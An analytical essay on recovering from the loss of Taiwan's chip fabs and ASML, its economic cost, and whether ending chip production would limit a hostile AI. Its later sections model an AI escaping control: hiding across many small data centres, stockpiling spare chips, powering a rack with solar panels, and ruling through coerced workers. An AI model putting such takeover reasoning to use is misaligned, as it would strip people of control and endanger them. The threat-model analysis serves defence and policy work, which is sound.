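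Some replacement capacity is already planned or under construction. Besides the second Arizona fab, TSMC plans to make 3-nanometre chips at its second Japanese fab from 2028. It is also building 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan, but the world would presumably lose these along with the existing ones. Focus Taiwan puts the cost of the first three Arizona fabs at $65 billion, or nearly $22 billion each, and TSMC now plans to spend $265 billion in the state. Money is unlikely to be the main limit, since governments would find the funds in a shortage this severe.

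The supply of lithography machines might limit how fast production recovers. ASML has capacity for about 65 standard EUV machines and 130 immersion DUV machines in 2026 (ASML, 2026). It plans to raise both by 30 percent in 2027 and is considering another 30 percent in 2028, which would bring EUV capacity to about 110 machines a year. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* that even this increase won't fully meet demand. Customers are already trying to secure machines for 2030, according to Shilov (2026) in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*.

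Many of the machines in that queue are for Taiwan, so if the Taiwanese fabs were gone, ASML could send those machines to whoever was rebuilding. Taiwan might lose 150 EUV machines, a guess based on the 340 that ASML has ever made. If ASML made 85 machines in the first year and 110 a year after that, it could replace them in under two years if every other customer waited, or in about three if the others took half of the output. Construction would take most of that time anyway, so an intact ASML would probably not delay the recovery by much. But fabs also need dozens of other types of equipment, and a single late one can hold up the whole fab.

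Surviving fabs could add some output sooner. TSMC is converting 5-nanometre machines in Taiwan to make 3-nanometre chips, and it might do the same in Arizona. ASML also sells upgrades that let installed machines print more wafers an hour. Gore-Langton reports that ASML's revenue from servicing and upgrades reached €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026. These measures help only existing fabs, and there are few outside Taiwan.

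A company new to chipmaking would take longer than TSMC. Focus Taiwan's *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (2026) quotes a veteran analyst who estimates that Elon Musk's planned chip complex in Texas would take five to ten years to materialise. Comparing that with TSMC's three to five years gives a rough idea of how much time experienced staff and a working process save. Musk may have access to both, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk* reports that TSMC might take part if it could run the project.

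### Could China fill the gap?

China is building its own lithography industry, which might make up for some of the loss. Its DUV programme is the more advanced part. Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that absorbed teams from two older lithography firms, planned to make about five immersion machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times. It would pass ASML's 2026 capacity of 130 in 2035 if its annual output then grew by 15 machines each year, or in 2030 if its output doubled each year.

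Those dates assume that the machines are good enough to use, which nobody has shown yet. The Straits Times' source said the machines needed further testing and were far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JPMorgan Chase pointed out that a fab needs a machine to stay fast, accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers, which a handful of early machines can't show. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo that China had announced a DUV machine with some fanfare several years ago, but that he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

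Only a month before the first deliveries, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted commercial-scale Chinese immersion machines in the mid-2030s. ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) unfairly treats the deliveries as an embarrassment for the group, whose forecast was about commercial scale, not first deliveries. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) gives a later date, 2038, for the first viable Chinese machine that can make 7-nanometre chips. James adds that Chinese suppliers have less than 1 percent of the market for the photoresist these machines use. China is much stronger in etching and deposition, so lithography and its materials hold it back.

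Chinese EUV is further off. Langdao Silex showed its 15-watt light source in October 2026. Commercial machines have used sources of about 250 watts or more for years, so a machine with a 15-watt source would take roughly 17 times as long to expose each wafer. Li reports that the source is three to five years from mass production and that problems with its power and long-term stability remain unsolved. The source is also only one part of a machine. An analyst cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* compares China's current position with where ASML was 15 years before commercial production. At ASML's pace, China would reach commercial production in about 2040, close to the late-2030s forecast by Low and colleagues.

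In the meantime, Chinese fabs can make some advanced chips with the DUV machines they bought from ASML. Killian (2026), in *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*, notes that SMIC has packed some transistor features more tightly than Intel does on its newest process, though at far greater expense. But SMIC's advanced output is small and mostly goes to Huawei, so the rest of the world couldn't rely on China for replacements. China would still keep most of its own advanced production while its rivals lost most of theirs, as long as its foreign machines kept running.

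### Three cases

Recovery time depends on what survives besides the fabs. Every duration in this table is an inference from the evidence above, not a published forecast. "Former volume" means the amount of leading-edge production (7 nanometres and finer) on the day of the loss.

| What the world loses | First large replacement output | Former volume |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's fabs only | 2–3 years | 4–6 years |
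| Taiwan's fabs and most of their staff | 3–5 years | 6–10 years |
| Taiwan's fabs and ASML | 5–8 years, mostly without new EUV machines | 10–18 years |

If the staff and toolmakers survived, TSMC could send thousands of experienced engineers to Arizona, Japan and any new sites. The fabs already under construction there would supply the first large increase in output. New fabs would take the three to five years that Wei describes, and perhaps a year longer because so many projects would compete for the same builders and equipment. BCG and SIA estimated in 2021 that replacing Taiwan's foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion. Three years still looks reasonable as a minimum, but the cost must be higher now that TSMC is much larger.

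Losing the staff as well would be a much bigger setback. Wei explained in April that TSMC keeps its newest processes in Taiwan because production has to work closely with research there. TSMC's Arizona employees know how to run the 4-nanometre process and are learning the 3-nanometre one, but they couldn't easily take over the research. Samsung and Intel would have to do most of the expansion, and their processes still have yield problems. They are well ahead of a newcomer, so the upper end of the Terafab estimate seems a reasonable upper limit for them too. On these figures, evacuating Taiwan's engineers, as McKinney and Harris proposed, could save two to four years.

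The third case is the most uncertain. ASML's mirrors come from ZEISS in Germany, and its light sources come largely from a subsidiary in California, so a disaster in the Netherlands would leave much of the necessary knowledge intact. If the survivors needed six years to ship EUV machines in volume again, and chipmakers needed four more to install enough of them and ramp up production, recovery would take ten years. If the suppliers and their knowledge disappeared too, a better guide is the 13 years between ASML's first prototypes and commercial production. Adding five years for the fabs gives 18.

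Switching to DUV wouldn't easily solve this problem, because ASML also has 98.7 percent of the market for immersion DUV machines, according to ChinaTechNews. Nikon of Japan makes most of the rest. Nikon and Aishengna would both have strong reasons to expand, and the range of five to eight years assumes that at least one of them could. Leading-edge production would fall a second time, a year or two after the loss of Taiwan, as the EUV machines in South Korea and the United States ran out of parts.

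Even a full return to the former volume would leave the world with fewer chips than it had expected. If production had been growing by 20 percent a year, it would have been about two and a half times as large after five years. A world that took five years to recover its former volume would therefore be making only 40 percent of the chips it had planned to make by then. An emergency might, however, speed up permits and construction in ways we can't predict from peacetime records.

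### What the loss would cost

Published estimates of the cost range from about $500 billion to $10 trillion, mainly because they measure different events. BCG and SIA estimated the cost of losing the chips, as did Avril Haines, then the US director of national intelligence. In *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* (2022), the economic research firm Rhodium Group estimated the cost of a blockade. Bloomberg Economics estimated the cost of a war in *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan* (2024).

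| Estimate | Event | What the figure counts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCG and SIA, 2021 | No production at Taiwan's foundries for a year | Revenue of electronics makers | $490 billion |
| Haines, 2023 | TSMC stops production | Loss to the world economy, each year for several years | $600 billion to over $1 trillion |
| Rhodium Group, 2022 | Blockade of Taiwan | Economic activity at risk, including $1.6 trillion in revenue of firms that need the chips | over $2 trillion |
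| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | War involving the United States | World GDP in the first year, including chips, trade and financial shocks | about $10 trillion |

Estimates based on revenue can overstate the damage to the economy unless they count only the final sellers' revenue. Suppose a company sells a phone for $1,000 and pays $600 of that to the firms that make the parts. If a missing chip stops the sale, the companies together lose $1,600 in revenue, but GDP falls by only $1,000 because it counts the parts once.

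In the chip shortage of 2021, carmakers lost about $210 billion in sales and built 7.7 million fewer vehicles, according to the consulting firm AlixPartners. Most of the missing parts were cheap chips made with old processes, many of which Taiwan also makes. Bloomberg Economics calculated that industries that directly use chips produce about 5.6 percent of the world's output, worth nearly $6 trillion a year. A chip shortage would cost less than that total because these industries also buy chips from elsewhere and could save the scarce ones for their most valuable products.

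All four estimates predate most of the AI boom. TSMC's revenue was about $69 billion in 2023, and the company expected growth of slightly over 40 percent in 2026, which would bring that year's revenue to around $172 billion. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI processors, made up 43 percent of its revenue in 2023 and 66 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The loss would probably cost more today than Haines estimated, but the increase would not be proportional to TSMC's revenue growth. AI chips already in data centres would keep running, so investment in new ones would collapse first.

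The cost of destroying the fabs is hard to separate from the cost of the war itself. Haines's range is only 6 to 10 percent of the Bloomberg Economics total, and not all of that can be attributed to a decision to destroy the fabs, because a war would stop most production anyway.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a complete loss of Taiwan's chips costs $1 trillion a year. If someone destroys the fabs, the shortfall might be 90 percent in the first year, then 75, 50, 25 and 10:

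$1 trillion × (0.90 + 0.75 + 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.10) = $2.5 trillion

If the fabs survive a short war and go back to work for their old customers, the shortfall might be 90 percent in the first year, then 40 and 10:

$1 trillion × (0.90 + 0.40 + 0.10) = $1.4 trillion

Destruction would then add $1.1 trillion over five years, assuming that Taiwan wins or the two sides settle quickly. If China held the island and foreign suppliers refused to support the fabs, the rest of the world would have to build replacements whether or not the old fabs were still standing, so destroying them would cost it almost nothing extra. Carrying out the threat would therefore cost the least after a Taiwanese defeat and the most if Taiwan might still win, but the decision would probably have to come before anyone knew whether Taiwan had lost.

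## How long could a hostile AI run on chips that already exist?

Ending chip production would not destroy the chips that already exist. Taiwan's output would probably take at least four to six years to return, and during that time a hostile AI (one or more AI systems acting against human control and interests) could keep using whatever chips it held. The calculations here assume that it gets the electricity and repairs it would need, which the next section covers.

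### How many chips are there?

A plain count of chips is misleading because a new chip can do the work of several old ones. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, uses H100-equivalents instead. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by that of NVIDIA's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. The measure ignores memory speed, so it is only a rough guide to what a chip can do in practice.

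Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were running if a chip takes three months to go from sale to use, or 12 million if it takes six. The stock had tripled in a year. Epoch AI's more recent *AI chips* puts growth at 2.6 times a year. At these rates, the total sold would reach 52 to 60 million by the end of 2026, with 42 to 48 million running. The examples below assume 40 million running, a round number slightly below that range.

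The gap between chips sold and chips running also means the number running would keep rising for a while after the last fab closed. It would rise by about a quarter if owners installed everything they had already bought.

A large part of the stock is in a few places. Epoch AI tracks the biggest AI data centres using satellite images and building permits, and estimated on 3 December 2026 that they held 46 percent of the world's running AI compute, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 79 percent. It lists 99 sites, led by Colossus 2 in Memphis with 1.475 million H100-equivalents. The five largest total about 4.9 million, an eighth of the assumed stock of 40 million. Ownership is even more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

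In *The Closing Window*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, Barnett (2026) says that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI computing power. Epoch AI's catalogue shows only about half of this computing power in such centres, partly because the catalogue is incomplete. Many sites too small to attract notice could together hold a lot of chips. A hostile AI spread across hundreds of these sites would be much harder to find than one in a large data centre in Memphis.

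No single AI has access to all these chips. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 10 to 15 percent of those running, and the five best-equipped AI developers together probably had less than half. An AI that turned hostile inside one company might start with a tenth of the world's stock or less, and it would have to break into other data centres or rent space in them to get more.

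### How many does an AI need?

A tenth would be plenty to keep an AI running. Training a model means adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters or weights, over weeks or months. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip), and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the leading systems had already passed 100,000 chips. Running the finished model takes only a few chips, because it mainly requires enough memory to hold the weights.

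Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the case of Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters. At half a byte each, its weights take up 500 gigabytes. NVIDIA's GB200 rack joins 72 chips with 13.4 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory between them, or about 186 gigabytes per chip:

500 ÷ 186 ≈ 2.7

So three chips can hold the model, and a fourth leaves ample room for the text it is processing. Outsiders don't know how large the best closed models are, but one ten times the size of Kimi K2.6 would still fit in a single rack.

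A rack can also work on many tasks at once, because each time it reads the weights from memory, it can use them for every task in the batch. Epoch AI calculates that a GB200 rack can handle about 870 short requests together before adding more stops helping. For requests with 25,000 tokens (word fragments), which are closer to what an AI agent handles, the number is 130. By the end of 2025, NVIDIA had sold about 48,000 racks of this type and its successor. At 130 tasks each, they could have run more than 6 million tasks at the same time, and they made up only about 40 percent of the world's AI compute.

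If 99 percent of the 40 million H100-equivalents disappeared, the remaining 400,000 would equal about 2,200 GB200 racks, enough for nearly 300,000 such tasks at once. A hostile AI would be far weaker with only that hardware, but it would still have ample computing power. Losing chips would reduce how much the AI could do long before it threatened the AI's ability to run at all.

### How often do chips fail?

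Most published data on chip failures count interruptions, which matter to a company paying for a training run, rather than chips that never work again. The best-known record is Meta's account of training its Llama 3 language model in 2024. Meta used 16,384 H100s and logged every stoppage over 54 days. There were 419 unexpected ones, about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and faults in the GPUs' memory another 72. If each of those 220 faults had cost Meta a chip for good, the yearly loss would have been

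220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 0.09

or 9 percent. This probably overstates permanent losses, since technicians can return some faulty chips to service after a reset or repair. On the other hand, the chips were fairly new, and 54 days is too short to see them wear out. The run was hardly crippled. Meta's staff had to step in significantly only three times, and the chips did useful training for more than 90 percent of the period.

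An older Meta run went much worse. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on data-centre faults, reports that training OPT-175B on 992 of NVIDIA's older A100 chips took more than 105 restarts, one every 14 hours. Dealing with failures took 56 percent of the training time, according to a survey cited in *ReviveMoE* (2026). Multiplying the hours between stoppages by the number of chips gives about 14,000 chip-hours per stoppage for OPT-175B and 51,000 for Llama 3. Better software and more experienced operators probably explain the improvement. The H100 itself doesn't, because each one has memory errors 3.2 times as often as an A100.

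*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) covers a much longer period, with two and a half years of GPU errors from Delta, a large research system with A40, A100 and H100 chips. The researchers found that memory went more than 30 times as long between errors as the rest of the GPU hardware, and that the weakest part was a small processor that manages the chip. Memory caused a third of the GPU-related stoppages in Meta's run, but the two counts aren't directly comparable because many errors never stop a job. The Delta researchers also simulated larger systems and concluded that operators would need 5 to 20 percent spare capacity to cover for machines that were out of service. Operators would need this spare capacity continuously, but the shortfall it covers doesn't compound from year to year as permanent losses do.

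IBM's figures come closer to measuring lasting damage. According to *ReviveMoE*, IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month on its AI systems, and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If nobody could make those repairs, the monthly rates would add up to between 24 and 60 percent a year. Even then, a dead server may contain several good chips that someone could move to another machine.

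Network equipment seems less likely to run out. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites operating data from Alibaba in which 0.051 percent of the switches that connect racks crashed or had critical errors each month, or about 0.6 percent a year.

Chip failures disrupt training more than they disrupt running a finished model. Thousands of chips train a model in step, so one fault can stop them all and send the job back to its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its progress. Saving checkpoints can take 12 to 43 percent of training time. When a chip fails while running a finished model, only the tasks on its group of chips stop. An ageing stock of chips would therefore become awkward to use for large training runs well before it stopped being useful for running models.

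Epoch AI says an NVIDIA data-centre chip typically lasts 3 to 6 years, but that exact lifetimes are controversial. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. That figure reflects the arrival of better chips rather than the failure of old ones. The H100 only began shipping in 2022, so nobody has seen how well large numbers of them work after ten years of heavy use.

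### How fast would the stock shrink?

If a constant fraction of the remaining chips fails for good each year, the stock after t years is

S(t) = S₀ × e^(−f × t)

where S₀ is the stock when production ends, f is the yearly failure rate and e is about 2.718. The slow case below uses the 9 percent from Meta's run. The fast case uses 30 percent, which means an average life of 3.3 years, near the short end of Epoch AI's range. It also equals 2.5 percent a month, within IBM's range, with nobody repairing anything.

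| Years after production ends | Chips left at f = 0.09 | Chips left at f = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 74% |
| 3 | 76% | 41% |
| 5 | 64% | 22% |
| 10 | 41% | 5% |
| 15 | 26% | 1% |

Of 40 million H100-equivalents, about 26 million would be left after five years in the slow case and 9 million in the fast one. The world was running about 9 million around the middle of 2025 and about 16 million at the end of that year, so five years of fast losses would undo only about a year and a half of recent growth. Falling to 1 percent of the starting number, which could still support nearly 300,000 agent tasks at once, would take 15 years at the fast rate and about 50 at the slow rate, though a constant failure rate is not a reliable assumption over 50 years.

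The constant failure rate is the weakest part of the calculation, because chips that wear out tend to do so at similar ages. Suppose instead that every chip works for exactly five years. In a stock that has been tripling every year, two thirds of the chips are less than a year old and eight ninths are less than two. After three years without production, 89 percent would still be working, falling to 67 percent after four years and none after five.

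The real pattern probably lies between these two, with a young stock of chips holding up well at first and then declining faster than the table suggests. A hostile AI that expected this could keep some chips switched off as spares, since it needs so few to keep running. Spares would help only if idle chips age more slowly than busy ones, which is likely for damage caused by heat and current.

### Could better software make up for lost chips?

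Better software lets each remaining chip do more. If the computing needed for a given piece of work falls by a factor of g each year, the useful capacity after t years is

S₀ × (g × e^(−f))^t

Capacity holds steady when g equals e^f, which is 1.09 in the slow case and 1.35 in the fast case. In the fast case, an AI that became 35 percent more efficient every year could do as much work after five years as it did at the start, with only 22 percent of its chips left.

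Published estimates of progress are far above that, but they measure something different from what a hostile AI would need. Barnett cites estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If even the lowest rate applied to a hostile AI, the fast case would end after five years with 54 times the initial useful capacity (3⁵ × 0.22), and there would seem to be little point in ending production.

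These estimates are about training, and a method that reaches the same ability with a third of the training compute may produce a model that is just as large and needs just as much compute to run. Some of the gain carries over to running models, because developers also use better training to make small models do what only large ones could do before. Epoch AI found that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, but that drop also reflects cheaper hardware and competition between sellers.

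Researchers also made these gains while their chip supply was growing several-fold each year, which let them test more ideas at larger scales. Some of the gains came from better chips. AI developers have moved from 32-bit arithmetic to 8 or 4 bits on hardware built for it, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to reduce precision further. Epoch AI also found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while raw compute grew by a factor of 2.6. Its capacity index includes memory and the links between chips, so the extra growth reflects better hardware and would end when hardware stopped improving.

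Better software can speed up a given model on given chips only by a limited amount. When Epoch AI compared its calculations with real tests of a Kimi model, the software achieved 65 percent of the chips' peak arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their peak memory speed. Perfect software could make work limited by memory speed at most 3.3 times as fast, enough to offset four years of fast losses. The full gain is out of reach because part of the gap is time chips spend passing data to one another. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for the large one to check, raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times, but most commercial providers probably use it already.

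Any further gain has to come from better models, but the AI would need only slow progress to offset its chip losses. If progress slowed to a third of the lowest published rate, so that a threefold gain took three years, efficiency would still grow 1.44 times a year (the cube root of 3), more than enough to offset the fast losses. At a quarter of the lowest published rate, it would grow 1.32 times a year, and capacity would slowly shrink. Barnett adds that models able to automate AI research could improve algorithms rapidly just by running, without large training runs. A hostile AI of that kind would have the motive and the time to work on its own efficiency. It seems more likely than not that software would make up for failing chips for at least the first several years.

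### What does waiting cost?

If the stock of chips triples every year, ending production a year later leaves a hostile AI with up to three times as many chips. Chip failures would take 3.7 years to cancel that increase at the fast failure rate and 12 years at the slow one. A two-year delay would leave it with up to nine times as many chips, an increase that failures would take between 7 and 24 years to cancel.

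Growth may not stay this fast. The compute added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year, and it can't keep rising at the current pace for long unless AI speeds up the whole economy. Even if the stock only doubled each year, chips failing at the fast rate would take 2.3 years to undo the growth from a one-year delay. The threat to end production is therefore much weaker against an AI that becomes hostile late, when the stock is already large.

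### What would ending production limit?

Destroying chip production would mainly limit growth. Even if the stock of chips only doubled every year, it would be 32 times as large after five years. With no new chips, it would shrink to between 22% and 64% of its starting size, so a hostile AI that could have taken a share of that growth would have 50 to 145 times less hardware to draw on. This would severely restrict an AI whose plans required vastly more computing, such as running a whole economy of its own.

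A hostile AI could also use existing chips to train new models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that 1 million H100-equivalents could handle dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once. Training Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the largest known total when Epoch AI listed it. The Colossus 2 data center alone could repeat that run in about a week if its chips ran at 30 percent of their peak speed. A hostile AI controlling one such site could keep training models of that size for years.

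A hostile AI would find it harder to train much larger models. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Colossus 2 holds less than 4 percent of the assumed stock, so an AI that somehow gained control of every chip in the world could make its largest training run about 27 times larger, which is only two years of growth at the usual rate. It would also have to train across many separate sites, which is harder than using one, although Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that groups of about 5,000 chips may be able to carry out large runs together. With no more chips to add, the AI could still run each training job for longer or find better methods.

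## Could an AI make new chips without people?

No AI can yet make a chip, or keep a power station running, without human workers. The estimates of how long a hostile AI could run on existing chips assumed a continuing supply of electricity and repairs, which people provide. If AI systems learned to do all this work themselves, they could also replace destroyed fabs, so losing the fabs would only delay the growth of their hardware.

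### Self-sufficient AI

In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed that AI would count as self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every person on Earth suddenly died, using the chips, robots, mines and power plants that remained. Robots would have to maintain the power supply and the data centres, or the AI would shut down. At first the AI could multiply by making its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Eventually it would have to mine quartz, make wafers, print chips and build more power plants.

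The test depends on both what AI can do and what people have let it do. An AI might be able to run power plants through robots, but if human crews still did the work when everyone died, it might not build enough robots before the power failed. Cotra doesn't expect a gap between what AI can do and what people let it do to last more than a couple of years in the AI industry, because companies would race to automate their own production.

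Cotra also describes a weaker milestone, in which some people still work under AI direction. In her example, a thousand people do unskilled physical jobs, wearing head cameras and earpieces through which the AI instructs them, while millions of robots do everything else. She guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it, though nobody has worked out the real number. She wants researchers to track this number, because once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough to sustain the AIs.

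In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls the point where machines can just barely keep an industry going by themselves "adequacy". Farming hasn't reached it, because tractors raise yields enormously but still need farmers to run them. She thinks AI is close to adequacy in AI research and further from it in AI production, which includes fabs, their equipment makers and power plants.

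### Why Cotra and Lee disagree

Cotra debated her forecast in 2026 with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. In their piece *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra says self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, with a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

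Lee's main reason is that physical technology spreads slowly even when it works. Six years before the debate, he saw Starship's delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels, bringing lunch to people at a university, and wrote that they might soon be everywhere. They still aren't, though the hardware needed no breakthrough. Waymo's driverless cars could handle 99 percent of situations a decade ago, but nobody could predict how long the rest would take.

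These comparisons may be too pessimistic for chips. Lunch delivery earns thin margins, while AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make. Lee answers that replacing a fab's workers might not make the fab much faster. Cotra argues that automation would make it easier to build many more fabs, especially in countries that lack trained staff, and Lee agrees that more fabs would be profitable.

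They also disagree about robots' bodies. Lee says a robot can dance but struggles to pick up an object without crushing it, because its hands have a much poorer sense of touch and less fine control than human hands. Cotra thinks robots' "brains" are the bigger limit. The roboticist Rodney Brooks supports Lee, arguing that human dexterity relies on about 17,000 touch receptors in the hand, which current robots don't try to reproduce.

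Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, replies in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* that most industrial work doesn't need such hands. People with split-hook prostheses, two rigid fingers on a cable, farm and weld with almost no sense of touch. Binder sorted the tasks in an economy that makes only machines, materials and energy, and found that 33 percent require movement and manual dexterity. Maintenance and repair occupations, the hardest to automate, account for 18 percent of that manual work:

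0.33 × 0.18 ≈ 0.06

Jobs that are hard for robots make up only about 6 percent of all labour, but they are a larger share of the jobs left in an advanced fab, where machines already move and process the wafers and people mostly maintain and repair the machines. Binder is least sure about work done by feel in places a robot can't see, such as handling fasteners inside cabinets. The ASML engineer who found a distorted cooling hose by touch was doing this kind of work.

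Robots also have to last. If companies made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled production every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years, which might be enough for a small AI economy. But if each robot worked for only a week and nobody could repair it, only about 100,000 would be working at any time in the tenth year. Lee argues that once a prototype matches human abilities, building 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable robots would take another 10 to 20 years.

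### Know-how and the last 1 percent

Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know details such as which settings keep a particular machine working properly. An army that captured the fabs would face part of this problem, though it might find some of the staff.

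Cotra answers that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this know-how while the workers are still there to teach it, and that future AI may learn unfamiliar jobs quickly by reading, experimenting and making mistakes, as a new employee does. Binder adds that office jobs also involve a lot of unwritten knowledge, so an AI that could do all of them would already be good at picking it up. This seems right about AI's ability to learn, but learning also takes time and materials. Each wafer takes months to process, so an AI that had to find out by trial and error why its chips failed would wait a long time for each result.

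The many other jobs that chip production depends on may be even harder to automate. Someone has to mine the ore, climb telephone poles and crawl under floors to connect cables. Lee points out that these jobs are scattered across the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the 1 percent of the work that a robot can't do, that person has to be in Chile.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI supply chain has 100,000 sites with 50 workers each, or 5 million workers in all. If robots did 99 percent of the work, the rest would amount to 50,000 full-time jobs. But if each site needed one person present day and night, it would have to employ about five people in shifts, or 500,000 across all the sites. Lee accepts that the weaker milestone could come a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but he thinks it would take far more than a few thousand people, perhaps tens of millions.

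Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the scattered jobs at about the same time, much as language models learned coding, essay writing and conversation together. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that a few tasks that are hard to automate wouldn't hold up growth. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could take it on, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. This argument assumes that people cooperate. A hostile AI could not count on that, and if workers refused to do the remaining task, all production that depended on it would stop.

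An AI might also avoid humanoid robots by using specialised machines, redesigning equipment so that clumsy robots can service it, or developing tiny self-copying machines based on biology. Cotra thinks this last route could come before the robot one. Lee doesn't rule it out but thinks it might take decades. Nobody has shown that such self-copying machines can be built, but they would make fabs irrelevant, so destroying fabs would be no defence against them.

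Lee's estimate of fifty years seems too long if AI learns physical work as quickly as it has learned office work. Cotra's estimate of ten years leaves little time for thousands of suppliers to automate their hardest repair jobs. AI seems more likely to become self-sufficient somewhere between those dates, and to direct human workers well before then.

### What if an AI killed everyone now?

The research group AI Impacts argues that an AI which killed everyone today would also doom itself, because people run the power plants, make the spare parts and manufacture new chips. The group estimates that a GPU lasts five to seven years, but the electricity would probably fail much sooner, since many plants need regular fuel deliveries and all of them need repairs.

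AI Impacts argues that an AI planning to work out how to do these jobs afterwards would be risking its future on untested skills. It could practise first, but people would notice an AI running its own chip factory or power grid much more easily than one lying about its goals. An AI that didn't care about its own survival would have less reason to seize power, because the usual argument for seizing power depends on having long-term goals. AI Impacts admits that an AI might still destroy itself along with everyone else.

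One reader objected that the essay never tries to solve these problems from the AI's side, and so misses obvious partial solutions. Power is a good example. A single GB200 rack, enough to run a frontier-sized model, draws about 120 kilowatts. Solar panels produce perhaps a fifth of their rated power on average, so the rack would need

120 ÷ 0.2 = 600 kilowatts of panels

plus batteries for the night and some extra for cooling. An AI that prepared such a site could outlive the grid, perhaps by years. But pumps and power supplies would eventually break, and without capable robots it couldn't replace them or make another chip.

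AI Impacts is probably right that killing everyone now would be suicidal for an AI, though its end might come slowly. But an AI could take control without killing everyone. Cotra notes that it might rule securely while people still did essential physical work, so its dependence on people protects their lives more than their freedom.

### How much would AI speed up chipmaking?

An engineer who develops AI tools at a Samsung fab in the United States tried to estimate this in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, on the forum LessWrong. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the engineer defines as AI that does all computer-based office work at ten times human speed. World chip production currently grows by about 7 percent a year. The engineer expects AGI to raise that growth rate by 20 to 30 percent over the next two or three years, even if capable humanoid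 robots arrived too:

7 × 1.2 = 8.4 percent a year

7 × 1.3 = 9.1 percent a year

After three years at the higher rate, the world would be making only 6 percent more chips than it otherwise would. Growth in advanced chip production would rise from 14 percent a year to between 16.8 and 18.2 percent, so output after three years would be at most 11 percent higher.

The engineer expects physical delays to remain even when AI makes thinking abundant. Assembling and installing an EUV machine takes seven to nine months. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength. Raising the yield of a leading-edge fab usually takes one or two years, because a small change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350 and nobody can yet simulate all the interactions. Building a fab takes 18 to 38 months, and better planning might save three to six months. The engineer thinks robots would help little, because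 fabs already automate everything except maintenance and repair, and technicians can learn entry-level jobs in 8 to 10 weeks.

These delays are real, but the 20 to 30 percent figure is the engineer's guess, not the result of a model. The 14 percent starting point also looks low, since ASML has enough capacity in 2026 to increase the number of EUV machines in use by roughly a fifth and plans to make more in 2027. The engineer also treats ASML's suppliers as nearly fixed, which is reasonable over two or three years but not over ten.

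Binder considers a longer period and, using US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another, calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about every year. By contrast, chip production growing at 9.1 percent a year would take eight years to double. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Forethought expects AI-directed human labour to come before fully automated factories, and argues that this first stage could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.

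The forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Binder also expects the first doubling of overall production to take several years, because the robots and automated factories don't exist yet. Rapid growth comes later, when machines build most of the machines. But using machines to build machines works best for things that industry already knows how to copy, such as motors and steel frames. If the existing fabs and ASML were gone, an AI would first have to recover knowledge that took ASML decades to build.

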